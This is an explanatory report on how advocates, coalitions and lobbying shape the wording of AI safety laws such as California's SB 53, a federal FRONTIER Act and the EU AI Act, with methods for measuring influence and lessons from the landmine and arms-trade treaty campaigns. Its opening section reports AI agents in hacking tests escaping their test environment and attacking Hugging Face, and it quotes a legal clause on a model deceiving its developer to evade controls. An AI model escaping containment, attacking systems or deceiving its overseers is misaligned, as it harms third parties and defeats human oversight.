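# How coalitions, drafting and lobbying shape the negotiation of AI safety norms

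## What is negotiated, and who takes part

An *AI safety norm* is a shared rule about how companies should build, test or release advanced AI. It can be a binding law or treaty, or a voluntary code, standard or pledge. Governments and non-state advocates bargain over its wording before it takes effect. A *non-state advocate* is any organisation or person outside government that tries to change a norm's content, including AI companies, their trade associations, campaign groups, unions and researchers.

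A few words in a definition can decide whether a company has to do anything at all. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California already had a law, SB 53, that obliges developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds:

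- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), if death or bodily injury results;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term that starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

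Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the deception clause could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) found each of the clause's conditions arguable, most of all the one about catastrophic risk. In August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

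The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the same month as the breach, has almost the same four-part definition but omits the words about death and bodily injury, so loss of control would be reportable by itself. Lawyers could still argue over whether escaping a test environment amounts to loss of control, but the absence of casualties would no longer rule out a duty to report. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports, but for public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older and more general kinds of law.

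### Five kinds of text

| Kind of text | Who holds the pen | Who approves it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislators and their staff, often starting from an outsider's wording | The legislature, then a governor or president | California's SB 53 |
| Code of practice | Experts whom a regulator appoints | The regulator; companies then choose whether to sign | The EU's code for general-purpose AI |
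| Technical standard | Committees of specialists, many of them company employees | Usually national standards bodies, by vote | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems |
| Treaty | Government delegates, usually working from a chair's draft | States, by signature and ratification | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Company commitment | Company staff, sometimes together with officials | The company's leadership | The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments |

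Standards, voluntary pledges and laws influence one another. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it builds national and international standards into its safety plans, so the wording a standards committee chooses can shape what companies do under the statute. Pledges can also become law. The legislature noted in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already adopted published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and it made the practice compulsory.

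Company commitments are the quickest to write and the easiest to drop, but legislators sometimes ask for them anyway. In September 2026 three state lawmakers who had written AI safety laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, with outside verification. They expected the technology to advance faster than legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Later that month President Trump said technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police". CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports this, along with Governor Gavin Newsom's complaint that there was still no federal regulation.

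### The clauses that people fight over

Nearly every text on advanced AI centres on a *safety framework*, a developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. The duty to produce one falls on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and pledges up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found some version of the framework in all nine. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developer chooses its own danger thresholds, so the law mostly holds a company to its own promises. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements set by an official in the Commerce Department.

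A *computing threshold* determines which models the rules cover, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. For a standard design, this number is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, which a model with a trillion parameters would exceed after about 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting up the training. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its heaviest duties at 10²⁵. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The lower threshold therefore covered about six times as many models.

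Most American texts add a test of company size, and what the test measures matters as much as the threshold. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act applies to developers that, over a three-year period, have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI development. A young laboratory with rich investors and modest revenue would escape SB 53's main duties but fall under the federal ones.

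*Incident reporting* is the duty to tell an authority about specified failures by a deadline. California allows 15 days. Illinois's July 2026 law allows 72 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. Deadlines in the EU code range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights or property. The contents of the report are also negotiable. California requires little beyond the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that officials would have learned much about the Hugging Face attack from such a report.

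In a *third-party audit*, an outside firm checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois was the first state to require one every year. Two California laws from September 2026 regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require developers to commission audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors in California may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, held material responsibility at the audited company for what is being audited.

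*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the three state laws contain. On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, published a summary of a revised version that replaces this with "floor preemption". This would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its effect would depend largely on who judges whether a state law is stricter. By late November Trahan had not released the full revised text.

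### From mandate to implementation

A text usually goes through five stages: mandate, first draft, amendment, closing bargain and implementation. The room for change narrows through the first four stages and widens again during implementation.

The *mandate* is the decision about whether a text should exist and what it should cover. Outsiders can still change what will be negotiated at this stage. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier, stricter Californian bill, and commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy. The report favoured transparency, and the legislature cited it in SB 53. SB 1047 had also required a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included that provision, so its supporters had lost before the drafting began. It returned to the agenda only in September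 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, when Newsom signed an executive order that includes a government-verified version as a possibility.

Whoever writes the first draft sets the default, which everyone else must then work to change. An outsider can supply wording or persuade the drafters to copy a model from elsewhere. Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, circulated a discussion draft in June 2026. It adopted compulsory audits from the Illinois bill, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out, and made them twice-yearly, with auditors licensed by the states. It would also have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Legislators circulate discussion drafts to draw out such reactions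 while the text is still easy to change. In the July bill the compliance audit was annual, and a federal official would license the specialist bodies that assess the very largest developers, but the two texts don't show who prompted the changes.

During *amendment*, outsiders can rarely change a bill's purpose, but they can change much of its detail. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* lists changes to the Illinois bill that answered concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, the AI company Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. These changes spelled out auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of company secrets. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. TechNet,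 an association of technology executives, objected to the audit clause itself, arguing that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" with no national standard to measure against, but the clause stayed in the bill. In California, legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it by the final text.

The *closing bargain* is the last round, in which a few people settle the remaining issues that could keep the text from getting a majority or a signature. They typically delete provisions, add exemptions and tighten definitions. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and instead gave the legislature an annual report with recommendations. They also added exemptions, including one for dangerous information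 that is already public in much the same form. Outsiders can do little at this stage unless they can reach the negotiators to offer support or threaten opposition.

*Implementation* reopens negotiation over the text, because somebody has to interpret it, as an official did in judging that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to make its rules by notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers written comments from anyone. The bill would let the department raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so lobbying at this stage could free companies from the rules but not bring more companies under them. SB 53 has California's Department of Technology recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, with input from "academics, industry, the open-source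 community, and governmental entities". That list is open-ended, but it does not include campaign groups or unions by name. Delay also matters, because most duties under the Illinois law begin in January 2028, which gives Congress eighteen months from the signing to override them.

### What decision-makers need from outsiders

Officials and legislators listen to advocates largely because advocates have things they lack, especially information. AI companies hold most of it, and even independent researchers depend on the companies for it. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI confined them to an 18-day window, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local. Trade associations supply a different kind of information. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), for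 example, estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That figure is best read as advocacy. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that it rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

Ready-to-use wording saves a small legislative staff weeks of work. Anthropic published a transparency framework in 2025 and recommended it to lawmakers at every level of government. Unions do the same on their own subjects. California's union federation sponsored SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 despite opposition from the business group CalChamber, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

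Politicians also want *political cover*, meaning supporters they can point to when critics attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House 110 to 0, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Support from two of the largest developers makes it hard to call the bill hostile to industry.

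Campaign groups with members can also bargain with *votes*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an exit poll at that month's midterm elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for reasons such as electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence of demand for safety rules in particular.

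Researchers rarely bring votes, but they move between negotiations. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair on the EU code and a co-author of Newsom's expert report. CSIS says American and European texts are alike because the same few companies, academics and civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and some of those groups had the same philanthropic funders. Few people from the Global South took part.

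Advocates have four main ways of turning these assets into changed wording:

- A *coalition* is a set of organisations that agree on shared demands and divide the work of pressing them.
- *Model text* is ready-made wording that an advocate offers to lawmakers or negotiators for adoption.
- A *caucus* is a group organised around one issue inside a larger body, whether among advocates at a negotiation or among members of a legislature.
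- *Direct lobbying* is private or formal contact with the officials who decide on a text, in order to change what it says.

The dependence that lets advocates in also creates a risk of *regulatory capture*, in which regulation serves the regulated industry's interests over the public's. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirror existing company practice became law. This pattern could reflect capture, or it could reflect caution by legislators who began with measures they knew were workable. The industry is also not always united. In Illinois, two leading developers supported a bill while a technology trade group fought its audit clause. Distinguishing capture from caution requires evidence of what each party wanted at the start and what the text would have said without its efforts.

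## How influence on a text is measured

An advocate has influenced a text if the text would have read differently without that advocate's efforts. Nobody can observe the version that would otherwise have existed, so researchers estimate influence indirectly. In *preference attainment*, they score how close the final text came to what an advocate wanted. In *process tracing*, they reconstruct the history of a single clause. In *draft comparison*, they check successive versions of a text for changes that match advocates' submissions.

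### Preference attainment

To score an actor on one disputed point, a researcher lines up the options on a scale and marks the actor's ideal and the final outcome:

attainment = 1 − |outcome − ideal| / largest possible distance

The upright bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. The largest possible distance is the gap between the two most extreme options under negotiation. An actor scores 1 if it gets exactly what it wanted and 0 if it wanted one extreme and got the other.

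A hypothetical state bill requires AI developers to report serious incidents. Proposals for the deadline range from 1 to 21 days, so the largest possible distance is 20. The bill as introduced allows 15 days, and the final law allows 5. A safety group and an insurers' association both want 3 days, so each scores 1 − |5 − 3| / 20 = 0.9.

Suppose the safety group drafted the amendment and persuaded the bill's author to introduce it, while the insurers' association sent a letter of support after the deciding vote. Without the safety group, the deadline would have stayed at 15 days, and both organisations would have scored 1 − |15 − 3| / 20 = 0.4. Without the insurers' association, the deadline would have been the same. The safety group's influence on this scale is therefore 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the association's is zero, although both scored 0.9.

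An actor with a low score can also have influenced the text. Suppose a developers' trade association wanted 21 days and scored only 0.2. If the safety group's amendment said 3 days and the association persuaded the committee to raise it to 5, the association still changed the law.

A text can match an actor's wishes for many reasons besides influence. The actor and the legislators may have reacted to the same event, such as the Hugging Face attack. An ally may have secured the change, as in the example. An actor may also adjust its public position to what it expects to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois audit law and would score well on it, but their endorsements are not evidence that either company changed the text. The amendments that addressed Anthropic's concerns are better evidence. Similarly, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a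 rule and one group's preferences does not establish regulatory capture, a point that Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) take up in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

The score also depends on the researcher's choices. If somebody proposes a 41-day deadline, the largest possible distance doubles to 40 and the safety group's score rises from 0.9 to 0.95, even though the law hasn't changed. Some clauses, such as a rule on who may act as an auditor, have no natural scale, so the researcher has to rank the options by judgement. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord used a coarser measure, taking a random sample of American rules and coding by hand whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it sought. Such scores are useful for comparing many actors across many issues, but they can't explain why some actors did well.

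### Process tracing

Process tracing tries to supply that explanation, one clause at a time:

1. Collect every dated version of the clause.
2. Find the earliest appearance of the new wording, inside or outside government.
3. Establish how it reached somebody with the power to change the text, using letters, meeting records, testimony and interviews.
4. Check what reasons that person gave for adopting it, and whether they gave them at the time or only later.
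5. Work out what would have happened otherwise, which means knowing the default wording and who else was pressing for the same change.

Some evidence counts for much more than the rest. One way to weigh it is to ask how much likelier it would be if the advocate had been the source of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the advocate was the source ÷ chance of it if not)

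In the invented case, a record of the safety group asking for a short deadline before the vote is weak evidence that it influenced the amendment, because many others might have asked too. If the group first asked after the vote, that would nearly rule out its influence. An odd phrase that appears in both the group's memo and the amendment is much stronger evidence. Suppose the phrase would appear in the amendment 60% of the time if the memo was the source, and 2% of the time otherwise. A researcher who began at even odds would then put the odds at 30 to 1 in favour of the memo. But the legislator may have wanted a short deadline all along and borrowed only the phrasing, so step 5 is still necessary.

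Public documents often lack the evidence needed for step 3, as with the FRONTIER Act's switch from twice-yearly to annual audits. Interviews can fill such gaps, but interviewees may slant their accounts because advocates want credit from their donors and officials want to look independent. The method is also slow, so a researcher can cover only a few clauses. Choosing them from famous campaigns will make advocacy look more effective than it usually is.

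### Comparing drafts with submissions

Draft comparison gives up some of this detail to cover many more clauses. The researcher splits the draft and the final text into separate duties and pairs each duty in the draft with its version in the final text. The researcher then finds the submissions that address each duty and judges whether the change went in the requested direction.

Measures of influence depend on what counts as a change. The White House office that reviews draft federal rules, known as OIRA, records only whether a rule changed during its review. Haeder and Yackee (2015) point out in *Influence and the Administrative Process* that this counts a trivial punctuation change the same as a rewritten duty. They instead used plagiarism-detection software to compare the versions before and after review, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate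 Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) used the same kind of software to measure how much wording agencies copied from interest groups' comments between 2000 and 2016.

Software that measures shared wording can misjudge what a change does. Replacing "15 days" with "150 days" adds one character but greatly weakens the duty, while a complete rewrite may leave the duty unchanged. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tested for this problem in rules of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their program scored the similarity of each duty's old and new wording, labelling close matches "edited" and looser ones "modified". The two researchers then judged the same pairs without seeing the labels, asking whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. Of 116 heavily discussed duties, the program classed 58 as only edited, while the researchers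 classed 15 that way. Agreement between the program and the researchers was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Public comments in American rulemaking

Most of the large studies concern notice and comment, the American procedure that the FRONTIER Act would use for its detailed rules. It suits researchers because the draft, the submissions and the final rule are all public.

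*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters, but not others, influenced the content of the final rules, and that business influence grew as the share of business comments rose. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage.

Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and distinguishes acknowledging a comment from changing a rule because of it. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. The law encourages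 this because agencies must respond to significant comments, a duty whose development Levin (2025) traces in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. An agency that ignores a serious objection risks losing the whole rule. A citation therefore shows only that officials dealt with the comment, even if an advocate presents it as proof of success.

In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules. Agencies made changes more than half the time when asked to clarify wording, but significantly less often when asked to change the substance. They replied to legal objections in much more detail than to other comments but rarely altered the policy in response.

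*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection, with 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. The researchers used language models to match comments to individual provisions and judge whether agencies adopted their wording or substance. For modified provisions, agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the matched comments and adopted the substance of another 11.8% in their own words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. People checked 51 of the cases labelled as direct borrowing and found that about 80% were labelled correctly.

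These rates can't be compared directly with Love's because the two studies count different things. Love started from the comments that agencies cited, while Spangher and colleagues started from provisions that had already changed or were new. Their calculation therefore excludes comments on unchanged provisions, which far outnumbered the modified ones. A match also doesn't show that the agency would have kept its old wording if nobody had commented.

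Fan and Yao extracted 12,243 duties from 29 proposed EPA rules, including duties that no one had commented on. Commenters had addressed only 684 of them. The agency revised 69% of the duties that five or more commenters addressed, against 51.5% of the rest. When they compared duties within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, so part of the gap probably exists because controversial rules change more overall. Duties that commenters opposed were no more likely to change than those they supported.

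The agency revised roughly 6,300 duties. Even if it had revised all 684 that drew matched comments, 89% of the revisions would have been to duties that no matched comment mentioned. Officials changing their minds, White House review and the threat of lawsuits could all explain such changes. The true share of revisions to duties that no comment mentioned may be somewhat lower, because Fan and Yao read only a sample of the attached documents in which many organisations submit their comments, and they didn't measure how many relevant comments their matching program missed.

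These studies also all start too late to catch some of the most valuable influence. If an advocate shapes a proposal before it is published, comparing the draft with the final rule won't reveal that influence. The studies mostly miss private meetings with officials too. Low rates of change after publication therefore show that comments seldom change a text much, but they don't measure how much influence outsiders have overall.

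### What commenters supply on AI

Tran and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the process, the evidence that commenters submitted to American officials working on AI. They tested a theory called *information capture*, which holds that well-resourced companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of technical material that others cannot match.

They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for AI-related dockets (the files in which an agency collects documents and comments on one proposal or request for information). They kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report and had drawn 13,698 comments in total. They removed 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664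 comments.

To extract the citations, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. They wrote separate prompts for a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for finding hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and compared its output with the hand-marked set. The model found 81–90% of the citation items, and about 80% of what it returned was correct. The researchers sorted most of the sources by type using fixed rules, and the rest using a second model and manual checks. This produced 26,540 classified citations, of which 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

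Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model that holds length constant and allows for repeated comments by the same organisation. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table gives the other groups' rates as multiples of the business rate.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
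|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

\* Chance could explain the difference from businesses.

A university comment had as many citations as a business comment twice as long, since doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4 in the same model. Businesses relied heavily on websites, citing research articles 83% less often and legal sources 94% less often. Their trade associations cited law and government documents much more, which suggests a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and the associations argue in the terms agencies use.

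No type of commenter reliably cited its own work more than the others did, although the researchers had expected companies to. Thirty-eight organisations of several types produced 55% of all self-citations. When companies cited their own research papers, 64% of those papers were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. Spangher and colleagues interpret their own, much broader data as confirming it, because industry devoted 63% of its claims to economic costs and law firms devoted 67% of theirs to legal grounds, and agencies are obliged to address both kinds of argument. The two findings are compatible, since a company can cite few sources and still make the arguments an agency finds hardest to ignore.

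Neither finding shows what the comments achieved. Calculating attainment requires knowing each commenter's ideal outcome and the final one, but Tran and colleagues did not record which policies a comment favoured, and many of the dockets have not yet led to any regulation. They also did not examine what each citation was for. The number of sources is a poor guide to persuasive power, since one unpublished test result from a developer could matter more to an official than fifty papers. The count may understate what some companies supplied, because it excludes reports appended to comments. Companies also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

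### Which demands survive in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so researchers can compare the final text with what organisations asked for earlier. In 2020 the European Commission had consulted the public on a White Paper, a policy document that set out its plans for AI. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) compared the White Paper and the Act with the position papers that organisations had submitted. Of the 440 papers, Lake kept the 326 that were in English and long enough to analyse.

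Lake listed words and phrases for each of several themes, such as fundamental rights, innovation, certification and governance. A program assigned each matching sentence to a theme, gave more weight to explicit demands, and totalled the results to show what each organisation emphasised. Lake then grouped organisations with similar profiles into six clusters, which partly cut across the usual camps. NGOs made up 43.5% of the rights-oriented cluster, and companies and business associations made up about 70% of the industry-oriented one. But the largest cluster, which focused on technical governance, included companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities.

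Finally, Lake profiled the White Paper and the Act in the same way and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each cluster matched them. This measure multiplies two profiles theme by theme, adds up the products and divides by the profiles' overall sizes. Two texts that emphasise the same themes in the same proportions score 1, however different their lengths.

Governance themes grew most between the White Paper and the Act. Prohibitions and controls on biometric surveillance also grew, while innovation and growth, liability, and general language about safety and trust shrank. The technical-governance cluster lost the least similarity, followed by the rights cluster, and the industry and innovation clusters lost the most. Lake calls this *institutional filtering*, meaning that a demand survives if drafters can turn it into an enforceable duty, a procedure or a job for a particular authority.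 Calls to protect rights survived where they became bans or requirements for human oversight, and calls to promote innovation survived mainly as specific instruments, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision.

The idea is plausible, but the measurements support it less than they seem to. The word list for governance includes "regulation" and "regulatory", and the AI Act, which is a regulation, uses that word for itself throughout. Some of the growth in governance language would therefore have appeared regardless of what anyone asked for, and the measurements would have favoured the clusters that used those words most.

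More fundamentally, the program recorded topics rather than positions. Lake gives the example of a complaint that a proposal would create a backlog at new testing centres, which the program coded under technical infrastructure because it contained the word "testing". In another example, the program counted a reference to a report by the Catalan Competition Authority as a belief about competition. A company that fought certification and a campaign group that demanded it could therefore have the same profile, and both would appear to match a law requiring certification.

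Lake does not claim to have shown influence. The thesis compares the start and end of a four-year process and leaves out the drafting and bargaining in between, so it can't separate the effect of legal form from that of particular advocates. Lake suggests interviewing Commission officials, the parliamentary teams that handled the bill and some of the organisations that lobbied on it to distinguish the two effects.

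## Coalitions of advocacy groups

A coalition can put one demand to many governments at once, but it makes influence harder to trace because every member can claim credit for the same clause. The usual model for such coalitions is the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992. Five years later, 122 states signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines.

### The parts of a coalition

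The landmine campaign's founding members had different skills. *Walking Together or Divided Agenda* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001) lists three organisations that worked on physical rehabilitation, one that cleared mines and two that worked on human rights. The campaign had between 40 and 70 member groups at the first conference, in 1993, and more than 1,300 by 1999. All shared a one-line platform, a total ban with "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes".

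Jody Williams coordinated the campaign with a very small secretariat. A photograph in the Nobel Prize's *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* shows Williams and two colleagues working on responses to the draft treaty during the final talks in Oslo. The secretariat could be this small because the campaign's members divided the work. Health workers described the injuries, human rights groups made the legal case, and national campaigns held conferences in countries such as Mozambique, Japan and India to recruit members and pressure governments.

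The campaign also supplied friendly delegations with reports and analysis. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) describes how campaigners helped politicians answer military objections. In April 1996 one founding member sponsored a full-page letter in the *New York Times* in which fifteen retired American military leaders, including the commander of the 1991 Gulf War, supported a ban.

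Finally, only states can adopt a treaty, so a coalition needs an *alliance with sympathetic states* that will present its proposals in the negotiations. Pietropaoli (2016), in *Binding treaty*, finds this arrangement in the talks on the International Criminal Court and in those on a complaints procedure for children's rights, where NGOs built a group of "friendly states".

### How the landmine talks left the consensus forum

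In 1995 and 1996, governments reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the only treaty that then restricted landmines. They worked by consensus, so any state could block a change. In May 1996 they agreed to prohibit mines that detectors cannot find, with a delay of up to nine years, and to allow mines that do not self-destruct only in marked areas. The campaign concluded that consensus would never produce a ban.

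Canada's government had reached a similar view. It invited interested states to a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, and more than 50 came. At the end of the meeting, Lloyd Axworthy, the foreign minister, called on them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written.

Canada and its partners designed the new talks so that opponents could not stop them. The organisers circulated a final declaration before the conference. Governments that could accept it attended as participants and the rest as observers. Later meetings made decisions by majority vote, and NGOs took part. The campaign had asked for much of this, urging the pro-ban states to keep opponents from "dictating the terms" or the pace.

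Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. According to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, a history on the Red Cross's website, the draft drew on the CCW talks and existing disarmament law. The campaign therefore does not seem to have supplied the basic wording. Support grew as the text developed, with 111 countries attending a meeting in Vienna in February 1997 and 130 attending one in Bonn in April. At the final drafting conference in Oslo that September, Norway gave the campaign an official seat.

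The United States joined as a full participant only in Oslo. It presented a package of five demands: an exception for Korea, a later starting date, a different definition of an antipersonnel mine, more intensive verification and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The pro-ban states overwhelmingly rejected its amendments, according to the Arms Control Association. A single American objection would have been enough to block the treaty in the CCW, but in Oslo the other states could adopt it without the United States, which did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out.

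The clearest sign of the campaign's influence on the text is the duty to help mine survivors. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* records that the draft discussed in Vienna and the two after it contained no such measure, but the final treaty did. No earlier disarmament treaty had included such a duty, and *The origins and influence of victim assistance* attributes its inclusion to the involvement of civil society and survivors. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and it is hard to see which government would have raised the subject without them.

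It is harder to tell how much the campaign did to keep exceptions out of the treaty. A campaigner from Human Rights Watch (2011), a founding member of the campaign, recalled arriving in Oslo afraid that many small amendments would ruin the treaty, then watching it get stronger over three weeks. But governments cast the votes, and Canada and the campaign wanted nearly the same outcome. Axworthy told NGOs in 1996 that they were "largely responsible for our being here today". His remark is strong evidence that NGOs put the ban on the agenda, though he was an ally with reason to be generous.

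### The Arms Trade Treaty

Campaigners next tried to repeat this success with small arms, launching the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA) in 1999. This was harder than campaigning against mines because police forces, armies and many civilians lawfully own rifles and pistols, so campaigners could not simply demand a ban. Gun lobbies and exporting countries also joined the major powers in opposing the campaign. Brem and Rutherford quote a criticism that IANSA's goals covered "virtually everything that comes under the umbrella of human security".

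In 2003 IANSA, Amnesty International and Oxfam started a narrower campaign, Control Arms, for a treaty on international arms transfers. Governments negotiated the treaty at the United Nations by consensus. The July 2012 conference failed on its last day, when the United States asked for more time and Russia and others followed. A second conference, in March 2013, failed when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Supporters then took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and adopted the treaty on 2 April by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions.

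Control Arms wanted stronger wording on all the points below. Comparing the July 2012 draft with the adopted treaty shows where the wording became stronger.

| Issue | July 2012 draft | Adopted treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Atrocities | No transfers made "for the purpose of" facilitating genocide and similar crimes | No transfers if the state knows that the arms would be used for such crimes, with attacks on civilians added |
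| Gender-based violence | States consider feasible precautions | Exporters must take the risk into account |
| When to refuse an export | If there is an "overriding" risk of serious harm | Same test; campaigners wanted "substantial" |
| Ammunition | Controls on exports only | Controls on exports only |
| Defence cooperation agreements | Treaty cannot be used to void contracts under them | Treaty cannot be used to void the agreements |

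The first two changes were large. Under the draft, a government could have armed a regime that it knew was committing atrocities, as long as helping with them was not its purpose. But many governments and the Red Cross also wanted these changes, so the comparison shows that Control Arms got what it wanted, not that it caused the result.

The timing of the move away from consensus helps to explain the other three rows. The landmine states left the consensus forum before drafting a treaty, so they never had to write one that the United States or Russia could accept. The supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty left only after the drafting was finished, so the text kept compromises made to win over reluctant states, although three of those states voted against it and others abstained. But the treaty began with much wider support among arms exporters, including the United States, which voted for it.

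### Breadth against precision

A larger coalition is harder to ignore, but it usually agrees on less. Suppose a safety group wants five things in a state AI bill: incident reports within 72 hours, a yearly outside audit, a shutdown switch, a right for citizens to sue, and a ban on training models above a certain size. It then recruits four allies, each of which rejects one demand.

| New member | Demand it rejects | Demands left |
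|---|---|---|
| Construction union | Training ban, which would cost jobs building data centres | 4 |
| Open-source researchers | Shutdown switch, which nobody can enforce on a model that anyone can download | 3 |
| Insurers' association | Right to sue | 2 |
| Start-up association | Yearly audit, because of its cost | 1 |

The coalition now has five members and one demand. In general, if it starts with *D* demands and each of *n* new members accepts any given demand with probability *p*, the expected number that everyone still accepts is:

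demands left = *D* × *p*ⁿ

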